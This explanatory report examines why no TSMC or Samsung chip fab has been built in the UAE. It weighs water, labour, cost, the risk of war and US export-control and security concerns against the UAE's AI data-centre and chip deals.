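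The denial and the report contradict each other less than they seem to, because a company can evaluate a site for a year or more and still truthfully say it has no plan to build there. Wei dismissed the story as a rumour, but the published replies do not address whether TSMC had met Witkoff or MGX. Most likely, the meetings took place but TSMC never came close to a commitment. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC quashes UAE fab rumors, but says AI demand remains fierce* is similarly cautious, saying that TSMC had ruled out the plant "at least for now".

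Wei's reason makes sense because a foundry sells to chip designers, not to the companies that use the chips. Abu Dhabi's AI companies buy finished processors from American designers such as Nvidia, so even a very large data centre in the emirate brings TSMC no direct orders. TSMC's existing overseas plants have customers nearby. Apple and Nvidia are American, Sony is a partner in the Japanese plant, and Bosch is a partner in the German one.

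For a plant in the UAE, a local customer matters more than shipping distance because the customer can commit to orders before construction starts. Distance is manageable because chips are light and valuable, and TSMC already flies them around the world from Taiwan. Altman's original plan would have made OpenAI a key customer of the new fabs, but there is no sign that OpenAI had promised to buy from a plant in the UAE.

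TSMC also had little capacity to spare for another large project. At the same meeting, Wei reaffirmed that TSMC would spend another $100 billion in Arizona over about five years. He had told Trump that this schedule would be "very, very difficult" to meet because of a shortage of skilled labour. TSMC was also delaying its second factory in Japan, which Wei blamed on traffic congestion around the first one.

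### Where the talks stood in December 2026

Neither TSMC nor Samsung had announced a fab in the UAE by early December 2026, and there are no known later reports of talks about one. Talks may have continued privately, since the earlier ones became public only through anonymous sources.

TSMC's latest expansion plans are in the United States. In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC was considering working with Elon Musk's Terafab chip project in Texas (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026)). TSMC's interposer contract with GlobalFoundries, reported that month in Combs's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement* (2026), is for work in New York. In June Wei had said that tensions in the Middle East "have added further uncertainty to the outlook" for the industry (KrASIA's *TSMC not afraid of competition as CEO wishes Elon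 Musk good luck*), and that uncertainty is unlikely to have made a fab there more attractive.

Samsung still does a lot of business in Abu Dhabi, mainly in construction and energy. Its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, went there in October 2026 to inspect a gas-fired power plant that a Samsung company is helping to build, partly to supply AI data centres. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung chairman visits UAE, encourages employees* that the group is looking for more work in data centres and energy, but does not mention a chip factory.

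Chip projects across the Gulf were worth $833 million in October 2026, according to MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026). That is less than 1% of the sum the Journal had reported for the UAE alone. The Gulf states were prioritizing chip design and assembly, which need far less capital than a leading-edge fab.

OpenAI and Abu Dhabi went ahead with the data centres instead, launching Stargate UAE in May 2025, the same month as the gigafab report. The UAE hopes that American technology companies will want servers there to reach users in Africa and India slightly faster, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 is building the one-gigawatt cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, within a planned five-gigawatt campus. In late October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start up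 that year but had not given a date (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

MGX has raised $49 billion for a fund that invests in all kinds of AI technology (Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*). OpenAI has worked with the American company Broadcom on a processor of its own design, a project that does not require OpenAI to own or finance a fab.

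## Practical obstacles and US security objections

People in the industry have long doubted that the Gulf has the water and labour for a fab. The analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, in *TSMC's Arabian Flights*, calls these "the old challenges", and Taiwan News listed both among the hurdles facing the 2024 talks. The labour problem is serious, but the water problem is mostly a modest extra cost.

### Water

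A fab rinses its wafers many times during production, and it needs ultrapure water because a stray particle or a trace of dissolved metal can ruin a chip. Filters first remove particles, and pumps then force the water through membranes that hold back most of the dissolved salts, a step known as reverse osmosis. Resins capture the remaining salts, ultraviolet light breaks down organic matter, and further equipment removes dissolved gases. The contaminants leave in what Real Estate Daily News calls reject water, so a fab takes in more water than reaches its wafers.

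The UAE gets most of its water by desalinating seawater. This water is drinkable but not pure enough to rinse wafers. Desalination plants add minerals back to keep the water from corroding pipes, and some of the boron in seawater passes through the membranes, which is a particular problem because boron changes how silicon conducts electricity. A fab in Abu Dhabi would have to remove the minerals and boron, but fabs everywhere have to purify their water. TSMC had to adapt its treatment plant in Phoenix to water high in calcium and magnesium. The main extra cost in the UAE is desalination itself.

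Figures in Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025) allow an estimate of that cost. TSMC's first Phoenix fab uses about 4.75 million gallons of water a day and recycles 65% of it. The other 35% is about 1.7 million gallons, or 6,300 cubic metres. Desalinating a cubic metre in a large modern plant takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours and costs at most about a dollar. Desalinating the fab's supply would therefore take about 22 megawatt-hours a day, which is less than one megawatt of steady power. It would cost at most about $2.3 million a year, for a fab that costs around $20 billion.

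Even a gigafab would need little water compared with what Abu Dhabi can desalinate. According to Axios, the first three Phoenix fabs need 16.4 million gallons a day, of which the city supplies only 4.2 million. At that rate, six such fabs would need 8.4 million gallons of fresh water a day, or about 32,000 cubic metres. Abu Dhabi's Taweelah desalination plant alone can produce about 900,000 cubic metres a day. Cooling would probably take more water in Abu Dhabi's climate, but even several times this amount would be well within the plant's capacity.

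Abu Dhabi is better placed than Phoenix for water because it can build another desalination plant, while Phoenix draws on the drought-stricken Colorado River. TSMC told a Taiwanese minister in 2026 that it was still worried about water in Phoenix, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026).

### Staff

TSMC's first Phoenix fab employed 3,000 people when it began production, and the company expects to need 6,000 for three fabs (Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025)). It expects staffing to grow similarly as it adds more fabs, so a six-fab complex would need about 12,000 people.

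Companies have made chips in Phoenix for decades. According to TSMC, the metropolitan area has more than 140,000 jobs in occupations relevant to semiconductors, and Arizona State University supplies most of the engineers the company recruits in the United States. TSMC still could not find enough qualified people. At the end of 2024, about half of its roughly 2,200 employees there had come from Taiwan, according to 9to5Mac. In May 2026 it was still short of labour and struggling to get visas for foreign staff.

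Visas would be less of a problem in the UAE, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners and employers routinely recruit abroad. Finding the engineers would be harder. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC has about 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan. If half of the 12,000 people for a UAE complex came from Taiwan, TSMC would have to send about 8% of its Taiwanese workforce while also trying to staff Arizona.

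A plant run by imported engineers would also do little at first for Abu Dhabi's old aim of creating skilled jobs for its citizens.

TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some reason for optimism. The first fab's trial run went so smoothly that it surprised the company, and the site made a profit of $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production. TSMC can evidently use its methods in another country, but it has not yet done so in one without an existing chip industry.

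### Money and time

In 2020 TSMC planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona. In July 2026 it raised that to $265 billion for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026).

TSMC has filed plans for a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County, Texas, to make chips at 2 nanometres or below, with production starting in 2031, according to *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* (Downing, 2026). Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the total. Six plants at this price would cost about $136 billion, consistent with the more than $100 billion reported for the UAE in 2024.

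Construction in Texas would run from 2027 to 2031, according to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026). TSMC still needs local approval for the tax incentive it wants. The state comptroller has backed the application, and the school district will hold a hearing on 10 December (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*, 2026).

A fab can take years to start making chips after its building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production until the second half of 2027. Before then, it has to install the machines and get them to produce working chips consistently, and customers have to test their designs on the new line (GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026)). If TSMC chose a site in the UAE now, it probably wouldn't make chips there before the early 2030s.

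Abu Dhabi had the money for the plant and could wait. The $136 billion equals about 45% of Mubadala's business, but the emirate has other, larger funds and would spread the cost over many years. TSMC expected to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone, according to BTW Media. Hutcheson argues that the high cost of chipmaking even attracts the Gulf states, because it keeps competitors out. However, a leading-edge fab needs costly new equipment every few years, and that expense made GlobalFoundries give up its 7-nanometre process.

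The UAE also has plenty of land and energy. The Gulf states promote both to AI companies (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). In Arizona, by contrast, TSMC is still trying to secure a stable power supply and has to deal with complex state rules on electricity use. Cheap power would help a fab in the UAE, but less than it helps a data centre, because machines account for much more of the cost of a leading-edge wafer than electricity does.

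### Suppliers and customers

A fab depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers of chemicals, gases, spare parts and repairs. In Taiwan, many are a short drive from TSMC's plants. TSMC wants its Taiwanese chemical and equipment suppliers to follow it to the United States, where it plans ten fabs in one state. Far fewer would move to the UAE for one complex. Abu Dhabi's large petrochemical industry could supply some materials, but it would have to learn to make them at the purity chipmakers need.

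TSMC also has major customers in the United States. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from the Arizona fab in 2026, and AMD plans to make future processors there using a process that TSMC has not yet put into production. The UAE has no chip designer of comparable size, which was Wei's reason for ruling out a fab in the region.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all design their own AI chips and operate in the UAE, could partly answer Wei by promising to buy from a local fab. But they have little reason to, since they can fly in chips made elsewhere, and wafers from the UAE would probably have to go abroad for packaging unless TSMC also built a packaging plant in the country.

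### The risk of war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately. An Iranian news agency later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

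A fab would be a more fragile target than a data centre. Amazon told its customers to move their work to data centres in other regions, which they could do over the internet. Moving chip production to another fab takes months, because the chip designer has to adapt its design and test it there. Even a brief power cut can ruin wafers in progress. A fab in Abu Dhabi would also rely on desalination plants on the coast, so an attack on those could stop production.

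The war also disrupted supplies. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers and flush out toxic residue. Its output stopped in March, and an Iranian strike damaged production lines that could take years to rebuild, according to the Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, was effectively closed to tankers.

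The helium shortage did less damage than many feared. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) thought a full crisis was unlikely, partly because suppliers prioritize critical industries. About ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® Helium supply Semiconductor supply chain Geopolitics* found little effect on chipmakers and noted that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. But these chipmakers were all far from the fighting, while a fab in Abu Dhabi would have had to bring in everything else it needed through a war zone, by air or through the UAE's ports outside the strait.

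Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims, and the company has built plants abroad partly because of the risk of war. A UAE fab would reduce its dependence on Taiwan, but so do its plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, none of which are within range of Iranian drones. The RUSI analysts caution that cheap energy and sovereign wealth will continue to attract data centres to the Gulf. Those advantages are a weaker argument for building a fab, which costs more and takes far longer to replace than a data centre.

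### Goodrich's argument about talent and a glut

Jimmy Goodrich, an associate of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objected to Altman's plan on economic as well as security grounds. In CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, Goodrich argued that the whole supply chain for advanced chips has to grow together, so money alone cannot speed up its growth much. A rushed expansion would take scarce engineers away from existing chipmakers. If it succeeded, it would produce more chips than the market could absorb, "wreaking havoc on the chip industry".

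The warning about talent has proved largely accurate. Even without a project in the Gulf, TSMC is short of workers in Arizona, and it has since planned four more fabs in Arizona.

The prediction of a glut looks much weaker after the shortages of 2026. In June, Wei said memory-chip makers had suddenly raised their prices by 400%, and KrASIA described the shortages as unprecedented. TSMC was adding capacity as fast as it could, and more fabs would have been welcome.

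Still, the events of 2026 don't settle the matter. A UAE fab approved in 2024 would not have been ready by then, and it might have opened after the shortage ended. The worst shortages were in memory chips, which Samsung makes but TSMC does not. Goodrich was also responding to a plan said to cost trillions of dollars. Altman's 36 fabs could plausibly have caused a glut, but six seem much less likely to, especially if they opened one at a time.

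Goodrich instead wanted AI companies, chipmakers and the government to invest together in a large American foundry. Customers who put in their own money would have a reason to buy the chips, which would reduce the risk of overbuilding. The same arrangement could work in the UAE in principle, but nobody is known to have offered TSMC such a commitment there.

### What worried Washington

According to Bloomberg's report on the 2025 talks, carried by the Taipei Times, some senior Trump administration officials worried mainly that a UAE plant would take money or managers away from TSMC's Arizona project, the centrepiece of the effort to revive American chipmaking, and that it could benefit China or Iran.

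Abu Dhabi's money would largely resolve the concern about funds, but TSMC would still have to find managers. It has a limited number of people who can start up a new fab, and Wei had already called the Arizona schedule very difficult. TSMC has since enlarged the Arizona plan by $100 billion and proposed the plant in Texas, so a UAE project would now compete for them with even more American work.

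The concern about China predates Trump's return to office. According to the New York Times article in the Oman Observer, some White House officials and congressional leaders feared in 2024 that AI infrastructure in the UAE could give China a back door to important technology. Sihao Huang of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told the newspaper that researchers had evidence of UAE universities working with Chinese universities linked to China's military. Goodrich pointed to G42's past ties to China but acknowledged that the company had reduced some of its investments there. These ties are evidence of an opportunity to pass chipmaking secrets to China, but they do not show that anyone in the UAE has done so.

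Officials were also concerned about Iran's influence in the region, but this objection has been harder to make since the 2026 war, in which Iran attacked the UAE and the UAE helped the United States. Smuggling is a more lasting problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig still warns clients of significant risks of export-control and sanctions evasion in the UAE, a major trading hub.

### Why a fab is riskier than a data centre

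The officials told Bloomberg that a TSMC fab would be much riskier than a data centre run largely by American companies. Washington can license each shipment of AI chips, refuse further shipments if it has doubts, and inspect the data centres that house them. The chips also lose their value within a few years as better ones come out, so if the UAE moved closer to China, the United States could stop supplying it and the existing data centres would gradually become outdated.

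A fab would give the UAE its own supply of chips, and people there would learn how to make them. Much of that knowledge consists of the exact settings for hundreds of process steps and ways to trace faults. Engineers keep it when they change employers, and inspectors cannot take it back. GlobalFoundries' factories and engineers are in other countries, which helps explain why Washington accepted Abu Dhabi's ownership of the company.

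The officials' argument is limited because a fab cannot run for long on know-how alone. It also needs spare parts, chemicals and visits from the toolmakers' engineers, so an American cut-off would badly hurt a UAE fab, though it might not stop production. China's SMIC has continued to make fairly advanced chips under US restrictions.

### Control through chipmaking tools

The Taiwanese company TSMC and the UAE could not build a leading-edge fab without American consent, because US export controls apply to American goods wherever they are and to many foreign goods that depend on American parts or technology. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, come from ASML of the Netherlands, but they contain a light source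 developed in California. ASML also needs permission from the Dutch government to export them.

If TSMC shipped controlled American tools from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, US law would treat this as a re-export and could require a licence. The rules also cover technical knowledge, including what an engineer explains to a foreign colleague. TSMC has dealt with these controls in China. At the end of 2025, Washington replaced the company's standing permission to bring American tools into its Nanjing plant with an annual licence.

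The Commerce Department relaxed its controls on the UAE in July 2026, but it still has a say over any fab there. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group of close partners that can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. As Greenberg Traurig points out, the change removed no licence requirement from the US list of controlled goods. It made more exceptions available, the broadest of which applies only to approved recipients. The notice mentions equipment for chip packaging but not fabs.

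None of the likely partners in a fab has that approval. UAE government agencies have it, but the notice excludes state-owned corporations, which would rule out Mubadala. TSMC is not on the list. MGX can expect favourable treatment when it applies for licences, but only for semiconductors and servers. Any of these partners could ask to join the list, and the US commerce secretary would decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

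### The case for working with the UAE

To address the security concerns, the chipmakers in the 2024 talks discussed letting the United States oversee production at the UAE plants and shipments from them, according to The Decoder. The details were still open, but such oversight could have let American inspectors check who ordered each batch of chips and where it went.

Such oversight would make it harder to divert chips to China but would do little to protect know-how. The United States could demand that only vetted foreigners work on the most sensitive steps, but this would prevent Emiratis from learning the technology, and Abu Dhabi wants a chip industry partly so that Emiratis can learn it. No published account explains how the two sides would have resolved this conflict.

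The Biden administration was not uniformly hostile. The National Security Council made a favourable statement on the partnership in 2024, adding that officials had "worked extensively" with the UAE on advanced technology for two years, but it did not endorse a fab.

At the White House that September, Altman warned officials that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would. He had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI was seeking Emirati money. The warning was reasonable for data centres and telecoms equipment, which Chinese companies can supply, but much less convincing for leading-edge fabs. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines for its own factories, so it could not equip one in Abu Dhabi to TSMC's standard.

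### The agreement on AI chips

The United States has been much more willing to sell the UAE finished chips. In May 2025, the two governments signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The Taipei Times reported that, under the terms then being negotiated, the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. John Moolenaar, the leading Republican on the House committee on China, called for safeguards first because of G42's past links to the Chinese technology company Huawei.

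These terms addressed Washington's concerns because American companies would control most of the chips, and the UAE promised to match its spending at home with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. The agreement also gave American chip designers a large new market without moving production abroad, as a fab in Abu Dhabi would have done.

The agreement was still in force in December 2026, and the July rule had made it easier to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) confirms that the UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The approved companies are G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American firms,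 including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or their own approval.

G42's exemption is temporary. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again, and their approval lapses on that date unless the Commerce Department extends it.
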